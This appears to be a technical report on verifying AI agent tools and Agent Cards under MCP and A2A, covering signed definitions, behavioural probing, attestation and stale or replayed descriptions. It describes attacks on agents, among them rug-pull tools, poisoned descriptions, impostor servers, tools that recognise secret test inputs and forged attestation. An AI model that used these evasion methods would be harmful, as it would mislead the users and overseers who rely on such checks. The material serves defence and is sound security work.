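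The client first checks the signature against a public key it already trusts. If the signature is missing or wrong, the client can hide the tool, warn the user or block it. Otherwise, it looks up the version the user approved. If the tool's version number is now higher, the client asks the user to approve the tool again. If it is lower, the client warns the user or blocks the tool, depending on its policy. If the number is the same, the client compares the hashes, because the content should be identical.

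The proposal's stated principle is that a published version never changes, but its sample code lets a user approve altered content under the old version number. A stricter client would refuse the altered content, because once a provider has broken the numbering rule, the user has little reason to trust that provider's version numbers.

Bhatt and colleagues also suggest including a hash of the tool's API contract, a technical document that lists the requests its back end accepts. The client would then detect if the back end began to require a new field, even if the provider hadn't updated the description. It wouldn't detect new code that did something different with the same requests.

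That limit affects the proposal's example of a rug pull, in which a wallpaper tool starts searching the user's documents and uploading financial files without changing its name or version number. If the provider doesn't change the signed definition or the API contract, every ETDI check on them still passes. The host program could stop the tool only by enforcing the permissions the user had approved, which covered internet access and changing the wallpaper but not reading documents.

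Bhatt and colleagues have published working code, but they report no tests of how well ETDI stops attacks or how users respond to its requests. ETDI would also need support from both tool providers and clients, and MCP still doesn't require signed definitions.

### The invoice agent's new payment address

Suppose an outside provider runs the MCP server behind the invoice agent's payment tool. One morning the tool has the same name but an extra input field, and its server is on a different host. The provider may have moved its service for good reasons, an intruder may have taken over its account, or the provider may have decided to divert the money.

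If the invoice agent has pinned the definition and the address, it stops before the next payment and alerts the accounting firm. But the alert looks the same in all three cases. ETDI can separate some of them:

| What happened | Pinned definition and address | ETDI |
|---|---|---|
| The provider moves its server and signs a new version of the definition | Alert | Valid signature, request for approval |
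| An intruder without the signing key alters the definition | Alert | Invalid signature, warning or block |
| An intruder without the key copies the old definition to a new host | Alert because of the new address | Valid signature, no request unless the signed content includes the address |
| An intruder with the key, or a dishonest provider, signs a new version | Alert | Valid signature, request for approval |
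| A dishonest provider changes only the code behind the same address | No alert | Valid signature, no request |

ETDI is most useful against an intruder who lacks the signing key and has to alter the definition. It is weaker against a copied definition, because Bhatt and colleagues don't list the server's address among the signed fields. An API contract sometimes contains an address, but signing the address explicitly would be safer for payments.

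The honest move and the fraudulent new version have the same result in both columns. A signature shows that the holder of the provider's key approved the change, but it doesn't prevent the provider from acting dishonestly. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed version 1.0.16 as easily as the 15 versions before it.

The accounting firm therefore needs evidence from outside the system. Before approving the new address, an employee could call the provider on the number in the contract, as a careful company does when a supplier announces a new bank account. Calling a number in the new definition would be useless, because an intruder could have supplied it. Calling the contract number would uncover a takeover but probably not a dishonest provider, who would confirm the change.

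If the provider changes only the code, neither method detects the change. The purchasing agents have even less information, because the invoice agent's Agent Card would stay the same in every row.

### Alerts that people wave through

Pinning works only if someone reads the alerts. Shen and colleagues include consent fatigue among the threats to MCP, and ETDI's requests for approval could add to it. In Kraishan's census, there was about one change for every 2.2 updates. Someone who has approved twenty corrected descriptions in a row is unlikely to study the next alert, even if it is about the payment address.

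A client can request approval less often by asking only about changes that affect where data goes or what a tool may do. Kraishan recommends that the registry treat a new endpoint host as a breaking release that requires renewed consent. In the census, 4.2% of the servers with several versions had moved to a new host, while 36.4% had rewritten their description, so a client would ask about hosts far less often than about descriptions. Given the *SchemaCaps* results, the client should also ask about any new argument that accepts a file path or an address.

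Changes of wording are harder to sort, because a tool's description alone can poison it. If the client approves every rewording automatically, a provider can publish an innocent description and add a malicious instruction later. An automated judge could pass only suspicious rewordings to a person, but this has the same drawbacks as using one to check Agent Cards.

The accounting firm can also limit the damage from a careless approval. Bhatt and colleagues propose a policy engine, a separate program that checks every call against fixed rules. One rule could allow payments only to suppliers' accounts already on file, and another could require two people to approve a new host. These rules wouldn't stop a dishonest provider from accepting a correct payment order and sending the money elsewhere, but a daily limit on payments would cap what the firm could lose before it noticed.

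## Behaviour that changes behind an unchanged description

If the payment provider rewrites the code behind its tool but keeps the same name, definition, version number and address, pinning and signatures can't reveal the change. Kraishan notes that registry data can't either. The accounting firm needs other evidence that the program it approved is still the one answering.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no rule for behaviour that changes while the description stays the same. The project's security group lists changes in behaviour after approval among its topics, but has not yet decided whether such a change counts as a new version, a reason to ask for approval again, or a security incident.

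### Four meanings of "the same tool"

Two tools can be the same in name, in key, in code or in behaviour, and any two of these can come apart:

| Same | Different | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Key | The payment provider replaces its signing key on schedule |
| Name | Code | The provider installs a new program at the old address |
| Key | Code | An agent with a valid identifier and credential runs a compromised model |
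| Behaviour | Name | A file server offers the same reading tool under its current name and an older one |
| Behaviour | Key | Two companies run the same unit converter, and each signs with its own key |
| Code | Behaviour | The official file server program returns different text because someone has altered the files |

The compromised model is an example from *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026). Both file server examples come from experiments that Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran on an official MCP server and reported in *ProbeID* (2026).

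An agent's behaviour matters most to a client, but the client can directly observe and test only the behaviour that shows in the agent's answers. It needs evidence about the code to check the rest.

### Testing a tool against its own record

ProbeID treats a tool as the same if it still gives the answers it gave when the client approved it. Suppose the invoice agent also uses an outside tool that works out the tax on each invoice. The check would run as follows:

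1. When the firm approves the tool, a program writes test inputs that fit the tool's input format, including extreme values and different combinations of optional fields. It sends them to the tool and stores the answers.
2. Before a later call, the program picks a secret random sample of these inputs and sends them again. If several tools claim to be the tax tool, each gets the same sample.
3. It removes fields that normally change from call to call, such as timestamps and request numbers, and puts the rest into canonical form.
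4. It scores each new answer against the recorded one, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. If one field out of five has changed, the score is 0.2. The average over the sample is the tool's distance from its record.
5. The program accepts the nearest tool if its distance is small and the next nearest is clearly farther away. Otherwise it abstains, and the client can ask a person. If there is only one tool to check, only its distance counts.

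### How many test inputs are enough

A small sample can mislead by chance. Chen and colleagues prove that the nearest tool is the right one with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of test inputs, *m*, satisfies

*m* > (2/γ²) · ln(2(*n* + *k*)/δ).

Here *n* is the number of tools in the registry and *k* is the number of impostors added to it, so there are at most *n* + *k* candidates. The accepted risk of a wrong choice is δ, and ln is the natural logarithm. The margin, γ, is how much farther the closest wrong tool is from the record than the right tool is, averaged over all possible test inputs. If the right tool always repeats its recorded answers, its distance is zero and γ is the distance of the closest wrong tool.

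The formula follows from Hoeffding's inequality. For one candidate, the chance that the average over *m* inputs is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2*m*ε²). The chance that at least one candidate's average is off by that much is at most *n* + *k* times this bound. The right tool comes out nearest if every average is off by less than γ/2, so we set ε = γ/2, require the total chance to stay below δ and solve for *m*.

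With ten candidates and a 5% risk, the logarithm is ln 400, or about 5.99. A margin of 0.5 then requires 8 × 5.99, or about 48 inputs, and a margin of 0.2 requires 50 × 5.99, or about 300.

| Margin γ | Inputs for 10 candidates | Inputs for 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48 | 67 |
| 0.2 | 300 | 415 |
| 0.05 | 4,794 | 6,636 |

An attacker gains little by flooding a registry with copies, because ten times as many candidates require only about 40% more inputs. Making the copy more accurate works much better, because a margin ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many inputs. Every candidate has to answer every input, so testing ten candidates with a margin of 0.2 takes 3,000 calls.

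The formula assumes that the right tool is among the candidates, which is false if the provider has replaced the program at the only address the client knows. In that case, the check compares the tool's distance with a fixed limit, which is the tool's normal variation plus √(ln(2/δ)/(2*m*)) to allow for chance, where δ is the risk and *m* is the number of inputs. At a 5% risk, this allowance is 0.06 with 512 inputs and 0.51 with seven. With a single input it exceeds 1, the largest possible distance, so any replacement would pass.

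### How ProbeID did in tests

Chen and colleagues took recorded answers from 402 real tools and built up to eight impostors for each tool they tested. Every impostor had the genuine description but returned altered values or left out a field. With eight impostors, ProbeID chose the right tool in 95.6% of cases. Three methods that choose by description were right in about 11% of cases, the same as a random choice among nine tools. In every case ProbeID missed, an impostor matched the genuine tool on all available inputs.

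The 95.6% result supports looking at tools' answers, but not ProbeID's particular way of scoring them, because checking whether two answers were identical worked equally well. In a similar test with four impostors, a crude check of each answer's type and length found the right tool 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.2% for ProbeID.

The program also scored high because it had to choose in every case. When Chen and colleagues required a gap in line with their theory, it decided only 69 of the 450 cases with eight impostors, all correctly. It abstained on the other 381 because no case had more than 12 test inputs.

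Which comparison works better depends on how much the answers vary. In a test that added changing fields the program didn't know to remove, exact comparison identified the right tool only 8.3% of the time, while ProbeID's distance still identified it 95.0% of the time. For tools that always give the same answer, exact comparison needs far fewer inputs. It treats an answer with one wrong field as wrong, whereas the distance gives credit for the fields that are still right.

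### Eleven weeks of real tools

The researchers also tested 59 tools on 16 real MCP servers and repeated the tests eleven times over eleven weeks, with the same inputs and server versions. The answers from seven tools changed by more than their normal variation.

Three of them report weather or air quality, so their answers should change. Another recommends pages from the documentation of AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Its distance from the record rose from 0.10 after a day to 0.54 after 22 days and 1.00 after 55, while two other tools on the same server didn't change. The other three tools changed when the researchers reinstalled the tools' servers at the same version numbers, because the installer had picked a different version of a library, which worded its error messages differently. Corelight found the same gap when it tested pinned servers.

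Answers can therefore change while the version number stays the same. But none of the seven changes looked malicious, so the study doesn't measure how often attacks occur, and a client that used such a test would mostly catch non-malicious changes.

Exact comparison would also miss some changed tools. When Chen and colleagues applied it to the last round of answers, with up to 32 inputs per tool, it rejected only three of the seven changed tools, plus one that had merely timed out. Of the four changed tools it accepted, three had just one recorded input, and the fourth's answers normally varied so much that no change could exceed the limit.

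### Wrong values inside a working agent

In another experiment, an agent running the open model Qwen2.5-32B carried out 16 tasks that used tools for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. Chen and colleagues replaced the tool servers with altered ones under the same names. Without ProbeID, 93 of the 1,476 calls they could check returned a wrong value, and wrong values appeared in 15 of the 16 tasks.

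With ProbeID, 20 of 1,159 calls returned a wrong value and nine tasks were affected. The program refused 102 calls, but it refused none in a separate run with the genuine servers. The fall in affected tasks from 15 to nine is encouraging, but with so few tasks the true reduction could be much smaller or larger.

The benchmark counted every task as a success, even when the agent had received wrong values. An operator who monitored only whether the agent finished its work wouldn't have noticed the attack.

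The protection took 126,428 test calls, while the agent itself made 1,323 calls. Exact comparison with at most 32 inputs per check took 8,412 test calls and left eight tasks affected. The researchers chose that setting after seeing earlier results on the same tools, so it may work less well elsewhere.

### Changes that the test inputs miss

In the experiment, the wrong values that got past ProbeID came from two tools. The first calculates the determinant of a stored matrix. The test inputs named matrices that nobody had created, so the genuine tool and the altered one both replied that the matrix didn't exist. The second converts several units in one request. The program could write only seven different inputs for it, and none used a conversion that the researchers had altered. Repeating the same inputs would not have helped.

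An attacker can create such gaps deliberately. If the tax tool still answers correctly on 90% of the test inputs, a random sample of 16 misses the change 19% of the time, and a sample of 32 misses it 3% of the time. But if the tool gives wrong answers only on invoices above a million euros, the tests might never include an input that reveals the change.

The sample has to stay secret, because a tool that recognizes the test inputs can behave as described on those and differently on everything else. Secrecy is hard to maintain for long, since the tool's provider receives the inputs and can record them. Chen and colleagues' threat model excludes attackers who learn from earlier checks.

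Small changes also force a choice between missed attacks and false alarms. A further study altered the answers to one input in twenty. Even with all 512 inputs, ProbeID accepted 14 of 22 altered tools that ran on the local machine. A stricter limit, added afterwards, caught all of these but also refused every legitimate update that changed an answer.

ProbeID can't detect data theft that leaves the answers unchanged, so the malicious version of postmark-mcp would probably have passed. If the tool is already compromised when the client records its answers, ProbeID will accept the compromised version and may reject a clean one that replaces it.

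Some tools also change something each time a client calls them. The accounting firm can't send 512 test payments to see whether its payment tool still works as before. Chen and colleagues suggest testing such tools in a sandbox, an isolated copy that starts afresh for each check. They tried this on a tool that adds to a running total with every call. The genuine tool never matched its own record when all the tests shared one copy, but always matched it when each check had a fresh copy. For the payment tool, however, the provider would have to supply the sandbox, and a dishonest provider could run honest code there.

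A client can monitor ordinary calls instead of making test calls. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) examines servers that behave well until clients trust them and then turn hostile. Its monitor learns the pattern of a server's answers during the honest period and compares later answers with that pattern. In tests with six agents, the monitor reduced attacks that relied on deceptive answers. It could detect when a server stopped working but could not prevent the failure.

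### Proving where an answer came from

A client can ask for proof of what produced a tool's answers instead of judging the tool by those answers. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) proposes this as a defence against a dishonest host. The host runs the agent's software and could swap its model or rewrite its output.

Each agent in VET has an Agent Identity Document, which lists its model and tools and specifies how to check the output of each. The agent's ID is a hash of this document, so an agent with a different model has a different ID. The A2A Agent Card also describes an agent, but it gives a client no way to check that a particular answer came from the components it describes.

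When the agent reaches a model or tool over the web, the proof can come from a notary, an outside service that helps set up the encrypted connection. Neither the host nor the notary can complete the connection alone. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange without being able to read it. The host can then reveal selected parts, and anyone can check that the answer came from the named server and that the host didn't alter it.

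If the invoice agent used VET, its customers could confirm that the payment provider's server had reported an invoice as paid, but not that the report was true. Grigor and colleagues assume that the notary is honest and that every outside service in the document behaves as specified, so their guarantee doesn't cover a provider that secretly rewrites its own code. A dishonest host can still show only the answers it likes, or reuse an old proof, because the proofs don't show when an exchange took place.

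The notary increased the time for a short request to Claude Haiku 4.5 from 1.8 to 2.5 seconds. By the 32nd message of a conversation, a request through the notary took 6.6 seconds, because each request repeats the conversation so far. That is acceptable for paying invoices but slow for a chat.

VET also allows purely cryptographic proofs of a computation, which don't require trusting a notary or special hardware, but they are far too slow for today's large models. Grigor and colleagues cite about 15 seconds per output for a network with only 61,000 parameters.

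### Hardware attestation

Attestation can show which program answered. The program runs in a protected area of a server, meant to be closed to the rest of the machine. When the program loads, the platform computes a hash of its code. After the program answers, the platform signs a statement containing that hash and a hash of the request and the answer. The client checks the signature with a key from the chip maker or cloud provider, then compares the code's hash with the one it approved.

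In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built this for OpenClaw agents on Amazon's cloud. Verification caught an altered line of code in all ten trials and an altered answer in all 100. Responses took 25% to 38% longer, and the larger machine the system needed cost 18.5 times as much, though still only 19 cents an hour.

If the payment provider ran its tool with attestation, new code would produce a new hash, and the invoice agent could stop before the next payment. The provider would have to agree to this, and someone the firm trusts would have to read the code behind the approved hash, because attestation shows which code ran but doesn't check that the code does what its description says.

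It also covers only the code that the hash includes. Jin and colleagues hashed an open-source safety filter and the program around it, so that developers could keep the agent private. A malicious developer could still study the filter and find ways past it. The filter also made mistakes, and in one test it recognized only 54% of unsafe content.

A check is weaker without a signature from separate hardware. In a simulation, *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) compares an agent's model, tools and standing instructions with approved values before each run. The program that monitors the agent makes this comparison. It can catch an unapproved update, but someone who controls the whole machine could also alter the check.

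### When the hardware is the weak point

Remote clients have to trust the chip and whoever has access to it. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) attached a small, cheap device to a server's memory and forged attestation reports on Intel's system for protected virtual machines. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's equivalent that lets whoever controls the hypervisor, the program that manages a server's virtual machines, forge valid reports.

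The chip makers don't promise to stop physical attacks. After researchers demonstrated an earlier one in October 2025, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) both called such attacks out of scope. This matters a great deal if the payment provider owns its servers, because the firm would be relying on hardware held by the company it wants to check. Attestation is more convincing if the provider rents protected machines from a large cloud company, although the firm then has to trust that company.

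A genuine attestation report can come from a different machine than the one that receives the client's data. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that combine attestation with TLS. An attacker could let a client verify a genuine server and then divert the client's data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the diversion.

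Even if the hardware is sound and the provider cooperates, these methods detect different changes:

| Change | ProbeID | VET with a notary | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New code makes the tax tool miscalculate a fifth of invoices | Detects it with enough inputs | Misses it | Detects it |
| New code makes an email tool send secret copies | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it |
| The tax tool's code is the same, but someone has altered its table of rates | Detects it if the inputs use those rates | Misses it | Misses it unless the hash covers the table |
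| The host swaps the agent's model | May miss it, because a model's answers vary | Detects it | Detects it if the hash covers the model |

The firm can run behavioural tests on a tool that only calculates, such as the tax tool, without the provider's help. The payment tool is harder to check, because the firm can't test it with real payments and a dishonest provider can refuse attestation. The firm can still ask its clients' suppliers whether the money arrived.

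## Stale descriptions and the harm they do

A provider that secretly rewrites its code leaves clients with a description that no longer fits the program. A client can also have this problem simply because it is reading an old copy of the description.

A copy of a description is stale if it matched the original when someone made it and the original has changed since. With O(*t*) for the original at time *t*, a copy made at time *s* is stale at time *t* if

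copy = O(*s*), but O(*t*) ≠ O(*s*).

A copy doesn't change when it goes stale, so a client can't detect the problem by inspecting it. The client has to check the original, or recent evidence that the copy is still current. A stale copy can become accurate again if the owner undoes the change to the original.

A registry entry copies the Agent Card on billing.example, and that card describes the invoice agent, so the entry can be out of date with the card, and the card with the agent. If the accounting firm stops handling foreign-currency invoices and forgets to edit the card, downloading it again won't help, because the card itself is out of date.

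Staleness is easy to confuse with tampering, expiry and abandonment, and each border has a hard case.

Tampering means altering a card's text. If a fraudster submits last year's card to a registry unchanged, the card is stale but not tampered with, even though the submission is malicious. A check for alterations won't catch it, so the client needs to check the card's age.

Expiry depends on a date that someone chose in advance. If a purchasing agent downloads a card at 11 a.m. with permission to keep it for a day, and the firm changes its endpoint at noon, the copy becomes stale 23 hours before it expires. An expired copy may still be accurate.

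*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) describes servers that moved to a new address while a registry kept the old one. These entries are stale rather than orphaned, because each server still has an owner who could correct its entry. The old address may have no owner, however, and an attacker who claims it has the same opportunity as with an orphaned registration.

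### Where old copies persist

| Place | How the copy becomes outdated | What renews it |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | The owner edits the card but not the entry, or the registry misses the update | A new submission or a successful synchronization |
| Crawler's index | The agent changes between two visits | The next visit |
| Client's cache | The agent changes before the copy's lifetime runs out | A new download |
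| Client's configuration | The agent changes after a developer has entered its details by hand | An edit by the developer |
| Conversation history | A tool changes or disappears, but earlier messages still mention it | Usually nothing |
| Past security verdict | The server changes after someone has examined it | A new examination |

A registry can fall behind even if every owner reports changes promptly. *OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper* (2026) describes a design in which registries and search services follow a bulletin of changes and can miss some if they lose their connection. It advises these services to show how far behind they are, and to refuse sensitive actions when their data is too old. Without knowing how far behind a registry is, a client can't tell whether an entry comes from a lagging registry or a current one.

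When a client's cached copy of an Agent Card expires, the client can send the server the tag from its last download to check whether the card has changed. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets the owner derive this tag from the card's version number or from a hash of its content. If the accounting firm uses the version number but forgets to raise it after an edit, its server will report the card as unchanged, and the client will keep the old one. A hash avoids this problem because it changes whenever the content does.

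In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the declared lifetime of a tool list is a prediction. MCP's *Caching hints* gives the example of an owner declaring that a list won't change for a minute. The owner may still have to change it after ten seconds. If the server marks the list as public, a shared cache may store it, so one outdated copy can reach many users.

A security verdict can also go stale, because it records how a server looked on a particular day. Li and Gao built a scanner that examines MCP servers before a user installs them, but they point out that a common way of starting a server downloads its latest version each time. After a restart, the user's computer may therefore be running a version that the scanner never examined.

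### A valid call to the wrong version

Most stale copies of an agent's description probably cause small failures, such as an invoice that the agent rejects because it no longer accepts the currency. More serious harm can occur, even without an attacker, when a call based on a stale copy succeeds.

The clearest example is a change to GitHub's MCP server. When a call gives only a name, version 1.3.0 creates a public repository, while version 1.4.0, released on 17 June (GitHub, 2026), creates a private one. The older tool definition described the setting as "Whether repo should be private" and gave no default. GitHub changed the default to reduce the risk that agents would publish code by accident.

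*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* shows how this improvement can backfire:

1. A client downloads the tool definitions from version 1.4.0.
2. The model wants a private repository. It reads that private is the default, so it correctly sends only a name.
3. The call waits for the user's approval.
4. Meanwhile, the operator replaces version 1.4.0 with version 1.3.0, perhaps because of a fault.
5. The user approves the call, and version 1.3.0 accepts it and creates a public repository.

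The model interpreted its instructions correctly, and the user approved the action it proposed. The client's copy of the description is stale, despite its higher version number, because the server reverted to an earlier version.

The researchers reproduced this with the unmodified GitHub software, using a local program to record the requests instead of creating real repositories. In one test, a stored tool list came from version 1.4.0, and an ordinary rolling update then replaced every running copy of the server with version 1.3.0. Every waiting call then produced a request for a public repository. An early version of Microsoft's Azure server had a similar problem. The client relied on public network access being off by default, but the older server turned it on.

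A notice that the tools have changed may come too late. In another test, the model GPT-5.6 Sol prepared a call to an invented tool, and the tool's default recipient changed while the call awaited permission. The server announced the change, but the client kept the prepared call. All 12 calls held this way went to the new recipient.

### Keeping a call with the version it was written for

The proposed remedy is formation-consistent dispatch, which ties each call to the tool version whose definition the model read. When the model prepares a call, the client saves that definition with a signed record of the server's program and configuration. If that version is still running, a gateway sends the call to it.

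The record may also name one replacement version, provided that this particular call would be safe there. To decide, a program analyses the replacement's source code and predicts what the call would do. It requires that

actual effects ⊆ predicted effects ⊆ approved effects,

where ⊆ means that everything on the left is included on the right. The program checks only that the predicted effects are within the approved ones. Whether the prediction covers everything the call might actually do depends on a profile, written and reviewed by people, of how that tool's code works.

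The gateway can use the replacement only after the original version has fully shut down. Later decisions can remove a version from the record but can't add one. If no permitted version is left, the model has to prepare a new call and obtain any approval it needs. Just before the tool acts, a last check confirms that the right program will run.

The researchers compared this with simpler policies. They prepared six calls under version 1.4.0, then left only version 1.3.0 available. Three calls specified a private repository and three used the default.

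| Policy | Explicitly private calls completed | Default calls completed | Requests for a public repository | New approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the original version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Refuse all calls after the change | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Allow all calls after the change | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 3 |

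These are repetitions of two calls, so the table shows that the method can separate safe calls from unsafe ones, but not how often it will. In a broader test of 32 official releases of four servers, the profiles handled 29 without changes. The other three, all from one database server, had reorganized code that the profile didn't recognize, so the program referred them to a person.

On a single computer, the checks took well under a millisecond. On a group of cloud machines, they added about 10 milliseconds to a typical call when calls came one at a time. With 32 calls at once, the system completed 63% as many requests per second as it did without protection. The larger burden is probably writing and reviewing a profile for each tool. The gateway also stops sending calls if it can't reach its registry of approved versions.

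With the GitHub server, a client could avoid the problem much more simply by always stating whether it wants the repository to be private, since both versions obey an explicit setting. This doesn't help with the Azure server, because its older version ignores the network setting. Explicit settings also don't stop a call from reaching the wrong version. When the researchers instructed models to use them, the arguments were safe, but 9 of 16 completed calls still reached a different release from the one the model had read about.

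### Tools that survive only in the conversation

A client may download a new tool list and still use an old list, because the conversation history contains earlier calls. Li and Gao call a tool that remains only in that history a "context-dangling tool".

Li and Gao tested four host applications, the programs that connect a model to MCP servers: Cursor, Windsurf, Cline and Claude Desktop. Each ran with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, except Claude Desktop, which supported only Claude Sonnet 4. They repeated each experiment five times for each of the ten combinations of host and model.

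The problem arises when a user removes a server and then continues an old conversation. The model finds no suitable tool in the current list, so it takes the removed tool from the conversation history and sends the host a request to call it. None of the four hosts checked whether the tool still existed, so their calls failed. After receiving the error message, the model could choose an unsuitable tool instead.

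Windsurf handled the situation best and Cline worst. The experiment had only five runs per combination, so it shows that the failure occurs but not how common it is. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be less likely to pick a tool from an old message. The hosts' omission is a separate fault, and a better model would only make it less visible. A host can fix it by looking up the requested tool in the current list before every call.

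That lookup has to include the server as well as the tool's name. In a separate experiment, Li and Gao gave two servers a tool with the same name, and Cursor called whichever came first in its list, even when the model had chosen the other. If a user replaced one email server with another, a call meant for the removed tool might therefore reach the new one, though Li and Gao did not test this.

Old results can mislead a model too. The invoice agent might check a supplier on Monday and find that the firm has approved payments to it. If the firm withdraws its approval on Tuesday, Monday's answer is still in the conversation. *TRAP* (2026) tested agents that received old tool results after circumstances had changed. Telling the model about a withdrawn authorization reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them.

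In the situations tested, checks outside the model eliminated actions based on stale records. In one method, the gateway gives each record a number that rises whenever the record changes, and it refuses any action based on a number lower than the current one. For the invoice agent, Monday's approval would have an outdated number by Tuesday. A simpler check confirmed only that a result concerned the right object, so it failed when the old result and the new action concerned the same object.

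### Replaying an old, correctly signed card

An attacker can also give a client a stale description on purpose. In January the accounting firm signs an Agent Card whose endpoint is an address at a hosting company. In June it moves the invoice agent to its own domain and signs a new card. The hosting company later gives the old address to another customer, a fraudster who has kept the January card. He submits that card to a registry, where a purchasing agent finds it.

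The purchasing agent checks the signature and finds it valid, because the firm did sign this text with this key and the text hasn't changed. The signature check can't detect that the firm has since signed a different text.

The A2A specification lists no issue date or expiry date among the fields of the signed header, and its sample card has neither. The card has a version number, but the steps for verifying a signature don't compare it with the number on an earlier card.

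The fraudster doesn't need the old address if the firm still runs an old server for customers who haven't switched. He could replay the January card to steer clients to that server, then exploit a flaw that the firm fixed only in the new one. An old card might also omit a login requirement that the firm has since added. AG2 mentions this danger for substituted cards in general.

Ehtesham and colleagues list this kind of rollback among the threats to ACP and propose making descriptions immutable once the owner publishes them. That would not stop an attacker from replaying the January card, which is unaltered. Pinning can make matters worse, because a client that approved the January card and never saw the June one will find that the replayed card matches its stored fingerprint.

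The firm could revoke the key that signed the January card, since A2A forbids clients to use revoked keys. But it would then have to sign its current card again with a new key, and any client that hadn't received notice of the revocation would still accept the January card.

Messaging systems have a related problem, because an attacker can resend a signed instruction. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) describes a system in which each agent records the steps it has accepted and refuses to perform one twice. The agent can delete a record after the task's deadline, because any later copy will fail the deadline check. Clients can't use quite the same rule for Agent Cards, because they may need to read the same card many times.

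### Counters, expiry dates and signed timestamps

Software updates have had this problem for much longer. The Update Framework, a 2009 design for securing them, describes attacks that would work equally well on agents' descriptions. In a rollback attack, the attacker offers files older than those the client has already seen. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps offering the files the client already has, which prevents it from detecting newer ones. The Update Framework's *Security* gives the principle behind the defence: "Trust should expire if it is not renewed."

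The framework adds a version number and an expiry date to the signed part of each descriptive file. For an Agent Card, a client following the same rules would accept a card with number *n* and expiry date *e* only if

the signature is valid, *n* ≥ the highest number already accepted, and the current time is before *e*.

The version number reveals a rollback only if the client has a record of a newer card. A new customer's client has no such record, so it would accept the January card until the card expired. An expiry date a year away would give the fraudster plenty of time. Shortening that to a day would require someone at the firm to sign the card every morning, so the firm would have to keep an important key readily accessible.

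The framework solves this with a separate signed timestamp. A program regularly signs a short statement that identifies the current files by their hashes, and each statement soon expires. The key that signs these statements has to stay online, but the keys that sign the files can stay offline.

If the accounting firm issued a daily statement valid for 24 hours, the last one to mention the January card would expire within a day of the card's replacement. After that, the fraudster could still present the card, but without a valid statement. The client would have to require a statement, because otherwise the fraudster could leave it out.

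| Attack | Version counter | Card valid for a year | Daily signed timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old card offered to a client that has seen a newer one | Stops it | Stops it once the card expires | Stops it within a day of the card's replacement |
| Old card offered to a new client | Misses it | Stops it once the card expires | Stops it within a day of the card's replacement |
| Current card offered again and again to hide a later one | Misses it | Stops it once the card expires | Stops it within a day of the card's replacement |

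Someone who steals the timestamp key could make an old card look current to new customers, but only until the card itself expires. They couldn't sign a card with an endpoint they chose.

A thief with the key that signs the cards could do that, and could also publish a card numbered one million, so that clients would reject the firm's next genuine card as a rollback. The Update Framework calls this a fast-forward attack. To recover, the firm replaces the affected keys, and clients discard the numbers they had stored under the old keys.

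The counter also has to be separate from the software's version number. GitHub's operators may have good reasons to return from version 1.4.0 to 1.3.0, and a client shouldn't treat that as an attack. If they republish the older tool definition with a higher counter, the client can detect that the owner chose to go back. It can then discard any pending calls that rely on the newer default.

Some invoice agents need several signed documents, such as a public card and a longer private one for logged-in customers. An attacker might combine a new public card with an old private one. In the framework, this is called a mix-and-match attack, and a signed list of the versions that belong together prevents it. The timestamp then covers the list.

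None of this guarantees that a client gets the latest card, because an attacker who controls its connection can block every download. But the client will detect a problem when its last timestamp expires. It should then stop sending invoices and alert someone, although the cause may just be that the accounting firm's timestamp program crashed over the weekend.

A timestamp also can't correct a mistake in the original. If the firm stops accepting foreign currency but forgets to edit its card, the program will keep signing a fresh statement for that card every day, and the purchasing agent will still find out only when an invoice fails.

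## How fast descriptions go out of date, and how to recheck them

A purchasing agent that downloads the invoice agent's card every hour will rarely use an outdated copy, but the card will be unchanged nearly every time. To choose a sensible interval, the purchasing agent's owner needs to know how often descriptions change.

### A simple model

Suppose a description changes at random, λ times a day on average, and a client downloads a new copy every *T* days. The chance that the original has changed by *t* days after a download is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). Averaging this over the *T* days between downloads gives

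share of time the copy is out of date = 1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*))/(λ*T*).

In the official MCP Registry, a median of 1.47% of entries changed per day between late April and late July 2026. At that rate (λ = 0.0147), a copy rechecked every 30 days (*T* = 30) is out of date for 1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*))/(λ*T*) of the time, or about 19%.

| New copy every | Share of time out of date |
|---|---|
| Day | 0.7% |
| 7 days | 5% |
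| 30 days | 19% |
| 90 days | 45% |

For short intervals the share is close to λ*T*/2, so downloading twice as often halves it.

### Eighty-nine days of the MCP Registry

The rate of 1.47% comes from *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, in which Gautam Bharti shows why such a calculation misleads. Bharti's software checked the registry every four hours and saved a copy when something had changed, which gave 120 observations over 89 days. In that time the registry grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966, and 19,099 different servers appeared in total. For each server, Bharti hashed the whole entry and, separately, its short description of at most 100 characters.

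Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed at least once. At a daily rate of 1.47%, that share would have been 35.8% if every server were equally likely to change.

| Period | Entries changed, predicted from the daily rate | Entries changed, measured | Short descriptions changed, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 35.8% | 11.9% | 3.3% |
| 60 days | 58.7% | 16.3% | 5.5% |
| 89 days | 73.1% | 19.1% | 6.9% |

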